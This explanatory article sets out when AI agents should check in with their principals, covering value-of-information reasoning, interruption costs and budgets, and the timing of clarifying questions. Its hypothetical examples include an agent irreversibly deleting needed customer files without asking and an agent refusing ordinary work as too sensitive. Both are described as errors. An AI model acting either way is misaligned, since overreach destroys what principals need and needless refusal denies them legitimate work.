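# When AI agents should ask and when they should act: calibrated deference and over-asking

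## The two errors: asking too much and asking too little

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a company's file store, and chooses its own steps. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts until it has finished or needs a person's input. At each turn of the loop, the agent can go ahead or stop and consult someone, and it can err by asking too much or too little.

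Suppose an employee gives an agent access to a shared drive and types "clear out the old customer files". The drive holds two hundred folders on former customers. The agent cannot tell whether the employee wants them deleted or moved to the archive, where anyone with access can get them back.

One agent opens the first folder, finds a customer who left six years ago, and asks whether to delete or archive it. It then asks the same question about every other folder. By the thirtieth, the employee has stopped reading the questions, and somewhere past folder 140 she clicks "delete" on records that the accounts team wanted. By lunchtime she has spent longer answering than it would have taken to sort the drive by hand. Another agent takes "clear out" to mean "delete", empties the drive in under a minute and reports success. Ten of the folders held records the firm still needed, and there was no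 backup.

The case is invented, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists almost the same accident among the risks to prevent. A user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop, and the assistant deletes all the files. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, in which an agent writing a quarterly report spends thirty actions on the wrong table before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. It could have avoided the wasted work by asking one question at step two.

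A check-in is any point where the agent stops for a person's input before going on. Some check-ins are clarifying questions about what the principal wants; others are permission prompts, where the agent asks a person to approve or refuse a specific action. Over-asking means checking in when the expected benefit is smaller than the burden on the person asked. Overreach means acting alone when the agent should have checked in, either because it guessed wrong or because it lacked authority. Authority is the right to take an action, granted by someone entitled to grant it. Calibrated deference means checking in when, and only when, the situation warrants it.

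Over-asking is defined by what could be expected before the question was asked. If the employee answers "yes, delete it, as you thought", the question may still have been worth asking, just as insurance is not a mistake because a year passed without a fire. Likewise, an agent that had no right to delete the folders has overreached even if nobody ever misses one.

So a count of questions is weak evidence of whether an agent asks too much. Gulati and colleagues ran three models, all since overtaken by newer ones, through a hundred sessions each of office tasks with part of the instructions missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They class GPT-5.2 as an over-clarifier, but the label is odd because the model asked nothing in nearly half its sessions, and every session had something missing. Some of the gaps were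 harmless, so 52% may have been too high, but it may also have been too low. Gemini's rate was more clearly too low, because the set included tasks that an agent fails without the missing information.

### Four reasons to check in

The most familiar reason for an agent to stop is to learn what its principal wants, as in the storage case, which depends on what an instruction means. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. An agent booking a flight can look up the fares, but it has to ask whether its principal would rather leave at six in the morning than pay another $200.

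An agent may also stop to ask for authority to act. An agent that handles invoices might know exactly which supplier to pay and how much, but still need the finance manager's approval because only the manager can release a sum that large. In 2025, OpenAI required its assistant to keep to the scope agreed with the user, even when a step outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest, and to ask before widening it.

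A check-in can catch a mistake by the user, who may have left out a "not", or by the agent, which may have picked the wrong items. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails so that the user can recover them. OpenAI marks immediate deletion as a violation. The user wrote "delete", so the meaning was hardly in doubt; the check-in guards against the agent including something it should have left alone. A user who meant exactly what they typed might call the approved reply over-asking.

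The remaining reason is to keep the person informed. Before restarting a shared server in the middle of the afternoon, an agent tells the administrator and waits for her reply so that she can warn her colleagues, even though she may have nothing to decide. Usually the agent can send a notice and continue. Waiting makes sense only when the person has to do something first.

A single check with the user can serve all of these purposes. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf and everything charged through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant sends back a short plan and asks for corrections. The plan includes flights from San Francisco, which the assistant assumes should be non-stop, three nights in the hotel, a budget of $4,000, and all reservations made within 24 hours. The assistant is checking a preference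 when it mentions non-stop flights, and seeking authority when it proposes a budget the user never named. The user can also spot a wrong date, and now knows what the assistant is about to charge to the account.

The storage agent could do much the same in one message, reporting that it has found two hundred folders, proposing to archive them all, and asking whether the employee is allowed to dispose of customer records. But if she replies "yes, archive", she may have overlooked the question about her authority, and the agent could mistake her reply for an answer to both questions.

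Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some figures on how often each reason comes up. It used Claude to sort the common causes of stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 35% of cases the agent was offering a choice between approaches, and in 13% it was clarifying a vague request. Both concern what the user wants. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12%. Requests for approval made up 11%, and these could be about authority or about catching errors. The second-largest group, at 21%, fits none of the four reasons well, because the agent wanted diagnostic information or test results and was relying on the person to supply facts or carry out a task. Keeping people informed is not among the common causes, perhaps because a coding agent can report as it works. Anthropic cautions that some of the agent's questions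 may have been unnecessary.

### Deference, obedience, refusal and caution

Deferring means leaving a decision to the person entitled to make it, while obeying means doing as one is told. In the storage case, the agent that deleted everything obeyed the instruction on one reading, but it did not defer, because it chose between the two readings by itself. An agent can also defer while voicing disagreement. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back on a bad instruction while respecting the user's final decision.

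An agent that refuses a task makes the decision itself, while an agent that checks in leaves the decision to the user. The two can look alike because the agent stops in both cases, but an agent that declares customer records too sensitive to touch has decided that the files stay where they are. Refusal is appropriate when the action breaks a rule the user can't override. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and the model must follow the rules at the top of the ranking whatever a user or developer tells it. Asking the user for permission to break one of those rules would be pointless because the user can't grant it.

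General caution is different again. A cautious agent might archive all two hundred folders without asking, because archiving can be undone. This is often sensible, but it is still a guess, and sometimes a bad one. If the employee was acting on customers' requests to erase their data, the agent would report the job as finished while the data still sat in the archive. A cautious agent might also stop at every doubt. Anthropic observes that such an agent gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

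### Why the errors compete, and when they do not

An agent's check-in threshold is the level of risk or uncertainty at which it stops to ask. The agent may never compute this threshold, but any consistent habit of asking implies one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the storage agent ranks the two hundred folders by how unsure it is about each, and plans to delete whatever it does not ask about. The ranking is imperfect because some of the ten folders that matter look like rubbish, while many worthless ones look important. If the agent asks about only the fifteen most doubtful folders, it catches six of the ten and deletes the other four. If it lowers the threshold and asks about eighty, it catches nine and deletes one, but seventy-one of its questions change nothing. Moving the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other, and no setting eliminates both.

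The trade-off between the two errors, however, depends on what the agent knows. If it first reads the firm's retention schedule, which lists how long the firm must keep each kind of record, and opens the latest document in every folder, its ranking improves, and twelve questions might now catch nine of the ten. The employee gets fewer questions than under the high threshold, with no greater loss to the firm than under the low one.

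Experiments show the same thing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also did somewhat better than one that always asked. These results would not be possible if asking less always meant satisfying fewer preferences. Another language model simulated the users, so the results are better evidence about the quality of the agent's choices than about the patience of real people.

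Agents that ask equally often can differ in how well they judge when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask clarifying questions, tested several methods on a mix of vague and complete instructions. Methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they correctly judged whether a question was needed.

An agent can make both errors at once. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits and needs. On tasks that involved finding information, where users most often left out requirements, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question more than 5% of the time. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.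 The 53% probably overstates how many questions were unnecessary, since some users had asked to review actions first and wanted confirmation. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Checking the website would have been more useful than asking the users.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a theoretical study of agents that share one busy person, points out that an agent can keep searching for an answer while its question waits in the queue. If the agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question, and the person never has to deal with it.

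Better information cannot settle every case. An agent with excellent judgement about the folders will still be unsure of a few and need a threshold for when to ask about them. It may also find out who has the right to approve a deletion, but that does not give it the right to approve one itself.

### The missing standard

The companies that build agents acknowledge both errors but leave the line between them to judgement. Anthropic writes of striking a balance between pausing too often and not often enough. OpenAI's 2025 text tells the assistant to avoid trivial questions, to confirm before potentially costly actions when an instruction looks mistaken, and not to ask so often that users learn to approve everything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world effects. Developers still have to decide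 what counts as trivial or costly.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on good judgement in situations that instructions do not address, and on faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

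A principled standard for when an agent should check in would have to apply before anyone knows how things turn out, and it would have to rest on reasons that a principal could examine and dispute. The obvious candidate is to weigh the value of an answer against the burden of asking, which works well for the choice between deleting and archiving. It is less clear what this standard implies for an agent that already knows what its principal wants but has no authority to act.

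## When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists define an answer's value of information as the expected result of the best choice made with the answer, minus the expected result of the best choice made without it. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) to make probability and utility theory usable for practical sampling problems, such as how many items in a delivery a buyer should test before accepting it. Ronald Howard devoted a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, to the value of information. An agent deciding whether to consult its principal has much the same choice as the buyer, between acting on what it knows and spending time or effort to find out more.

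### The storage case in numbers

Take the employee who typed "clear out the old customer files", and treat the two hundred folders as a single decision. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants the files kept in the archive and a 90% chance that she wants them deleted. If it deletes files she wanted kept, the firm spends $500 rebuilding records. If it archives files she wanted deleted, the firm loses $30 in storage fees and tidying up. (These are made-up figures.)

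Without asking, deleting has an expected loss of 0.1 × $500 = $50, and archiving has an expected loss of 0.9 × $30 = $27. So an agent that cannot ask should archive, even though it thinks she probably wants the files deleted.

If the agent can ask and her answer is always right, it can do whatever she says without loss. The University of Illinois course *ECE 307* compares a source like this to a clairvoyant. In 90% of cases she answers "delete", which saves the firm $30, so asking is worth $27 on average. When she answers "keep", the agent archives the files, as it would have done anyway. The $50 expected loss from deleting doesn't add to the value of asking, because the agent was never going to delete without asking.

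Real people misread questions and think of the wrong folder. Suppose her answer is right only 80% of the time, whichever outcome she wants. Out of 1,000 such requests, she wants the files kept in 100 and deleted in 900, and her answers fall out like this:

| Her answer | Wants them kept | Wants them deleted | Total loss if the agent deletes | Total loss if it archives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep" | 80 | 180 | $40,000 | $5,400 |
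| "Delete" | 20 | 720 | $10,000 | $21,600 |

The agent should archive when she says "keep" and delete when she says "delete". It then loses $5,400 + $10,000 = $15,400 over the thousand requests, or $15.40 each, so her answer is worth $27 − $15.40 = $11.60. Its value has fallen by more than half because one answer in five is wrong. If her answers are right only about 65% of the time, they are worth nothing, because the agent should archive whatever she says.

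### The general formula

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for an AI agent in two steps. The agent first works out how well it can expect to do by acting now:

V(b) = max Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

The symbol θ stands for something the user might want, and b(θ) is the probability the agent gives it. U(θ, a) is the utility of taking action *a* if θ is what the user wants, meaning how good the result would be. The sum runs over everything the user might want, and "max" picks the action with the highest total. The agent then works out the value of a question *q*:

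VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b′) − V(b)

The sum is over all possible answers *y*, P(y) is the probability that the user gives answer *y*, and b′ stands for the agent's beliefs after hearing it. In the storage case, V(b) is −27. If the employee is always right, V(b′) is 0 after either answer, so the question is worth 27.

For each question, the agent subtracts the burden of asking from its value. It asks the question with the largest positive remainder, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation, stopping when no question is worth the burden. An agent should therefore not ask about two hundred folders in turn, because the employee's first few answers reveal what she meant by "clear out" and make asking about the next folder much less valuable.

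The value and the cost must be in the same unit before one can be subtracted from the other, as Linköping University reminds its students. Somebody therefore has to put a price on a minute of the employee's attention, and that price depends on what she was doing when the question arrived. If one question costs her $10, a perfectly reliable answer leaves a gain of $17, and an answer that is right 80% of the time leaves $1.60.

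An agent that judges questions one at a time can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose the agent can safely delete a folder only if the customer's contract has ended and no dispute is open, and it gives each condition an independent 80% chance of being true. With the same losses as before, it should archive the folder whether it has confirmed neither condition or just one, so asking either question alone is worth nothing, while asking both is worth $19.20. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose assistant also looks only one step ahead, call this kind of estimate tractable but myopic.

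### Uncertainty is a poor trigger

Let *p* be the probability that the employee wants the files kept. A reliable answer is then worth the smaller of the two expected losses, min(500p, 30(1 − p)). At *p* = 0 it is worth nothing, because the agent already knows to delete. Its value rises by $5 for every percentage point and peaks at about $28.30 when *p* is roughly 0.057. It then falls more slowly, in a straight line, to $27 at 0.1, $15 at 0.5, $3 at 0.9 and zero at 1, when the agent is sure that she wants the files kept.

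The value of an answer peaks where deleting and archiving have the same expected loss. The agent is most uncertain about her wishes at *p* = 0.5, but the decision is easy there because archiving is so much safer. An answer is worth $15 at that point, the same as at *p* = 0.03, where the agent is 97% sure she wants the files deleted.

Many developers nonetheless have their agents ask whenever confidence drops below a fixed level. Suppose that level is 90% and a question costs $10. If the agent is 95% sure that the employee wants the files deleted, it deletes them, at an expected loss of $25 that it could have avoided for $10. If it is 70% sure that she wants them kept, it asks, although the answer is worth only $9. No single confidence level can produce the right policy, which is to delete when *p*, the probability that she wants the files kept, is below 2%, archive when it is above 67%, and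 ask in between.

The right policy also depends on the stakes. If the firm has a nightly backup, a wrongful deletion might cost $5 instead of $500. An answer is then never worth more than about $4.30, so the agent should not spend $10 on a question, however unsure it is.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two guessing games in which an agent loses 0.05 points for each question it asks. Naming the right animal earns 1 point, and naming the right disease earns 10. In the animal game, an agent that asked until it was 90% confident answered "alpaca" after seventeen questions. A second agent, which weighed the value of asking against the points it would lose, gave the same answer after eight questions, at 55% confidence. In the medical game, the first agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, while the second continued to the thirteenth question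 and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

That pair is a hand-picked illustration, but the researchers' wider tests also show that the best threshold changes with the penalty for asking. For one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the simpler rules was to ask until 90% confident when the penalty was 0.01 points per question, to ask until 50% confident at 0.10 points, and not to ask at all at 0.20. At the two higher penalties, the agent that weighed a question's value against its penalty did worse than the best simple rule. It relied on a language model's estimates of the probabilities, so its calculation could only be as good as those estimates.

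A related approach is to choose questions by information gain, the amount by which the agent expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. This is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a fair coin toss. Suppose the storage agent also has to name the archive folder and thinks the user is equally likely to prefer "Former customers" or "Old customers". Asking about the name would yield one bit, while asking about deleting, at *p* = 0.1, would yield less than half a bit. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask about the name first, even though hardly anyone would mind which name it chose.

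Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent's only goal is certainty. They also built a version of their assistant that pursued information gain, and tested it against the original on ambiguous factual questions. With a small language model and generous message-length limits, the information-gain version averaged about nine questions per conversation, compared with 5.6 for the original, and its answers were no better.

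### Can a free answer do harm?

If asking took no time or effort and the agent reasoned perfectly, asking could never lower the expected result. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

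In the storage case the proof is short. The agent could ask and then archive whatever the employee said, with the same expected loss of $27 as if it had never asked. Once it has the answer, it abandons that plan only if deleting now has a lower expected loss. So, averaged over the possible answers, it cannot do worse than $27. In general:

Σ max f(a, y) ≥ max Σ f(a, y)

Here f(a, y) is the expected utility of action *a* after answer *y*, multiplied by the probability of that answer, and the sums run over the answers. On the left the agent picks the best action for each answer, and on the right it picks one action for all of them. If the same action is best whatever the answer, the two sides are equal and the answer has no value. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to setting taxes. If a government chooses the best tax regime for each American state, the country's total income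 will be at least as high as under the best single regime for all fifty.

Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" means taking no money or time and giving up no other opportunity. A question to a busy person is never free in that sense, so the theorem doesn't justify an agent asking without limit. The theorem's other assumptions can also fail.

One assumption is that the agent knows how far to trust the answer. Suppose the employee replies in a hurry and is right only 60% of the time, but the agent believes her completely. It then wrongly deletes the files in 4% of cases and wrongly archives them in 36%, for an expected loss of 0.04 × $500 + 0.36 × $30 = $30.80. Archiving without asking has an expected loss of $27, so asking is worse even if the question itself costs nothing.

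The agent also estimates the value of an answer from its own beliefs. If it has barely considered that "clear out" might mean "archive", and puts the chance at one in a thousand, it will value the employee's answer at 50 cents and delete the files. An overconfident agent therefore sees little reason to ask when it most needs to. An agent that is certain of the employee's wishes will value her answer at zero, even if she lacks the authority to dispose of the records.

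Asking can also change the outcome. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a free summary that reveals the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without it. An agent planning a surprise dinner would make a similar mistake if it asked the guest of honour about allergies.

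Ahmed and Salow's own, stranger counterexample involves a clock with sixty positions but no markings, whose single hand an observer can read only to within one position. She is offered two bets, one on "odd" and one on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. Before looking, she can refuse both. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves her with 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so she bets on "even" and loses. The same happens wherever the hand is, so she would do better not to look. The case works only if she can't tell exactly which positions her glance has left open, because otherwise she could work out that the hand was on the middle one. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can be like that. Ahmed and Salow argue that a supposed platitude about looking before leaping should not depend on the answer.

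For agents built on language models, a more practical difficulty is that Good's proof assumes the agent chooses from the same list of actions before and after the answer. A language model usually generates a new short list each time, and it may leave out the best action even after a helpful answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that the answer still helps on average if its expected benefit is larger than the expected loss from such misses. Misses become rarer as the model proposes more actions. If each proposal independently has a 30% chance of falling well short of the best action, the chance that three proposals all fall well short is less than 3%.

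### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave an early account of how a software assistant could make this choice. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software may take the next step. The paper's example was LookOut, a Microsoft research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut used the text to estimate the probability that she would want to consult her calendar or make an appointment. It had been trained on about a thousand examples. It could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment for her to check.

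Horvitz gives each combination of the software's choice and the user's wish a utility between zero and one. With invented numbers, the utilities might be:

| | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If *p* is now the probability that she wants to schedule something, the expected utility is 0.4 + 0.6*p* for acting, 0.8 + 0.1*p* for asking, and 1 − 0.7*p* for doing nothing. LookOut should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which means doing nothing when *p* is below 25%, asking when it is between 25% and 80%, and acting when it is above 80%.

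The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the utility of an unwanted action falls from 0.4 to 0.1, LookOut should not act until it is 87.5% sure that she wants it to. When she is in a rush, ignoring a real request does more harm, so LookOut should offer help at a lower probability. If questions annoy her enough, LookOut should never ask, because either acting or doing nothing is always better.

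LookOut's problem was easier than the storage agent's because it had only one service to offer, and a user who did not want it could close the window. If LookOut could not identify a date in the message, it could show the user the whole week instead of guessing. An agent with access to a shared drive can take far more actions, some of them permanent. Even so, the method has lasted, and Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, presents Horvitz's paper to students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

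Horvitz also let users skip the utilities and set the two thresholds by hand. He observed that any threshold implies a judgement about harms and benefits, and a user can work out that judgement from the threshold she picks. If she tells the software to act above 80%, the odds at that threshold are four to one that she wants the action. She is therefore treating the extra harm of an unwanted action, compared with a needless question, as four times the nuisance of being asked about something she wanted. If that ratio looks wrong to her, she has a reason to move the threshold.

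## What interruptions cost and when they cost least

A single price for a question, such as $10, combines several kinds of loss. The employee has to read the question and work out a reply. If she was in the middle of another task, she has to stop and later find her place again. The agent may stand idle until she answers. If the question seems pointless or badly timed, she may also trust the agent less.

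The time a user spends answering grows with the number of questions, while the time she spends recovering her focus grows with the number of interruptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that she needs 30 seconds to answer each question and two minutes to get back into her spreadsheet after each interruption. Five questions scattered over the morning take twelve and a half minutes, while the same five in one message take four and a half. But to send them together, the agent must hold its first question until the fifth is ready, and meanwhile it either waits or works on a guess.

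### Losing one's place

Much of the evidence on interrupted work comes from experiments done on people about twenty years ago, which did not involve AI agents. Mark, Gudith and Klocke, in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), had 48 people, most of them German students, play a personnel manager answering a full inbox. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes. Some questions were about personnel, and others about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a company party.

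Leaving out the time spent on the supervisor, participants finished the interrupted rounds in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes for the quiet one. They made no more mistakes, though their emails were slightly shorter. Their stress, however, rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to recover the time they expect to lose. A manager who looked only at the finished emails would have missed the cost entirely. Questions about personnel disrupted the work about as much as questions about hot dogs, so an agent should not assume that a question is cheap because it concerns the job in hand. (The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption is not in this paper.)

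To study the timing of interruptions, Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks that most viewers agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of a step. Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for citations. Occasionally a full-screen news item appeared, and they had to choose a headline for it.

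Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher when interruptions came at the predicted worst moments rather than the predicted best ones. Participants also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Timing did not significantly affect how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them. The tasks were fairly long and the log recorded only whole seconds, so the study could have missed small delays.

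Bailey and Konstan (2006) used simpler tasks, such as adding and counting, and did find that badly timed interruptions slowed people down. People interrupted during a task took 3 to 27% longer than people interrupted between tasks, made twice as many errors and were 31 to 106% more annoyed. The effect of bad timing on speed therefore seems to depend on the work, while the effect on mood is more consistent.

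### Waiting for an agent that may need you

Natural breaks also seem to matter when the interruption comes from an AI system. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days as an assistant offered unrequested suggestions about their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the offers that came just after they had committed a finished piece of work. When the offers came after they had rejected one of the AI's edits, they engaged with only 31% and actively dismissed 62%. They engaged 46% of the time when the assistant interrupted because a request was ambiguous, the closest case to a clarifying question. Timing probably explains only part of the gap, because the offers also differed in content and someone who has just rejected an AI's work may not want more of it.

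The person also has to wait for the agent. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, and one said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". In a follow-up experiment with 16 people, six said they had to break off from a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. An agent that might ask a question can therefore take up attention without ever asking one. People can also miss the requests for input that agents do make, a monitoring difficulty listed in *ParallelPilot* (2026), which presents a tool for programmers who run several agents at once.

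Pu and colleagues tried making use of the time people spend waiting for an agent. They added a side panel, which users could ignore, showing decisions the agent had made and ideas worth exploring. With the panel, participants felt less scattered and spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. Some noticed choices they had forgotten to specify. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Asking a question while someone is already watching the agent saves them from switching tasks, but it may also take away a chance to rest.

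Even good help can annoy people. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of an AI helper for a game, four of ten players complained that it interrupted them. They rarely objected to the advice itself. One said it gave feedback on every update, before the player had finished updating.

### Interruption budgets

One remedy is to limit how often an agent may ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave agents an interruption budget, a hard cap on the number of messages in which they could ask the user optional questions. They tested eight language models, including GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6, on 382 retail, airline, telecom and online-shopping tasks, with three trials per model. Another model played the customer, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. For instance, a shopper looking for milk and cream did not volunteer her dietary needs, the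 package size or her price limit. Once an agent had used up its budget, the software blocked further optional questions and told it to continue with what it knew.

The researchers also wanted to distinguish good questions from bad ones, so they gave each question an attention cost:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here *r* is how easy the message is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable the question is, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores before seeing the user's reply. A question scores high on value only if its answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. With *r* = 16 and *v* = 8, a question costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. A muddled question about a price already on the product page might have *r* = 8 and *v* = 1, for a cost of 2.5. A session's cost is the sum of the costs of its questions.

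Compared with agents that could ask without limit, the capped agents did as follows:

| Budget | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The task reward figures make the budgets look better than they were, because agents that asked no optional questions already earned about 35 points out of 100. Unlimited asking raised this to only 49, and the last column shows how much of that 14-point gain each budget kept. But questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. A three-question budget therefore suits users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention, and unlimited asking suits the rest.

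Gentler methods saved less attention. Telling agents to ask sparingly saved only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also adapted Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method, but their version measured gains in the agent's confidence rather than in the result, and it saved no attention. When they combined it with a budget on three GPT models, the agents chose less valuable questions and earned 4.6 points less than agents with a budget alone, while using the same amount of attention.

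To check the attention cost formula against human judgement, the researchers had two professional annotators read 120 pairs of transcripts without seeing the scores. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of answers, excluding ties. The value score alone predicted their choices almost as well, at 74%, while the word count of the questions did little better than chance, at 57%. Pointless questions seem to tire readers more than long ones. However, the annotators were judging other people's conversations, and the researchers had chosen pairs whose attention costs differed by at least half a unit.

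Because a budget doesn't determine which questions an agent should ask, the researchers added a review step. The same model checked each proposed question against a stored record of the user's answers and the agent's findings, then approved it, replaced it with a better one or blocked it. This cut attention cost by another 13% and lowered reward by less than a point. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the stored record, it was no longer selective and did slightly worse than a plain budget at the same attention cost.

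These savings reflect only part of the burden of an interruption, because a simulated customer has no other work to return to and never keeps the agent waiting long for a reply. The formula also leaves out the logins and confirmations that company policy requires. These averaged about 3.7 per session, more than the 2.8 optional questions that unrestricted agents asked. If each required step also counts as one unit, the savings fall to 38%, 26.5% and 17%.

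The results also depend on how much the simulated customers volunteer. In a smaller test of GPT-6-Astra with a one-question budget, the review step raised reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when customers followed the test suite's original instructions. Budgets saved attention in both cases.

### When an answer stops helping

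An agent also has to ask in time for the answer to be useful. Gulati and colleagues measured how fast answers lose their value during a long task. They ran four models on 84 task variants with something missing from the instructions, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. The agent could not ask for the missing information. It came in a remark from the user after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions the model normally needed with full instructions.

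The missing piece could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for the clearest results:

| Task and missing piece | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
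| Tool use, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Coding, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Coding, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Coding, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. At 30%, about three-quarters of the benefit was gone, and at 70% all of it was. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet file, but the agents assumed a different format and built everything around that assumption. Missing inputs did less damage at first, because an agent can explore a database and often find the right table by itself.

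Late answers in the coding tasks still beat no answer, so the paper's summary is too strong when it states that an answer arriving after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. The evidence on context covers only 5 cases in tool use and 12 in coding, too few to show a pattern. In a third set of tasks, based on office work, the models failed so often even with full instructions that the effect of timing was hardly visible. Late answers did waste work there. The share of actions taken before the answer that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% mark to 22% at the 90% mark, although some of that exploration may have been useful.

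The earliest answer did best in every row of the table, but this doesn't show that agents should ask everything at the start, because the experiment gave the agent the right information without it having to ask. A real agent has to notice what is missing, and at the start it can't tell which gaps its own reading will fill. If it asks which table holds the customer records before opening the database, it may interrupt someone for a fact it was about to find. However, it can't find the goal in the database, and all the later work depends on the goal. Gulati and colleagues therefore advise agents to confirm the goal within the first few actions and to ask about inputs before the halfway point. When they let the models ask questions themselves, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%, both far too late for questions about goals.

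The storage agent should therefore ask "delete or archive?" before it starts. It can then read the retention schedule, open the folders and list the few it is still unsure about. If the employee is in a meeting, it can hold that list until she comes out, or interrupt her if a set deadline passes first.

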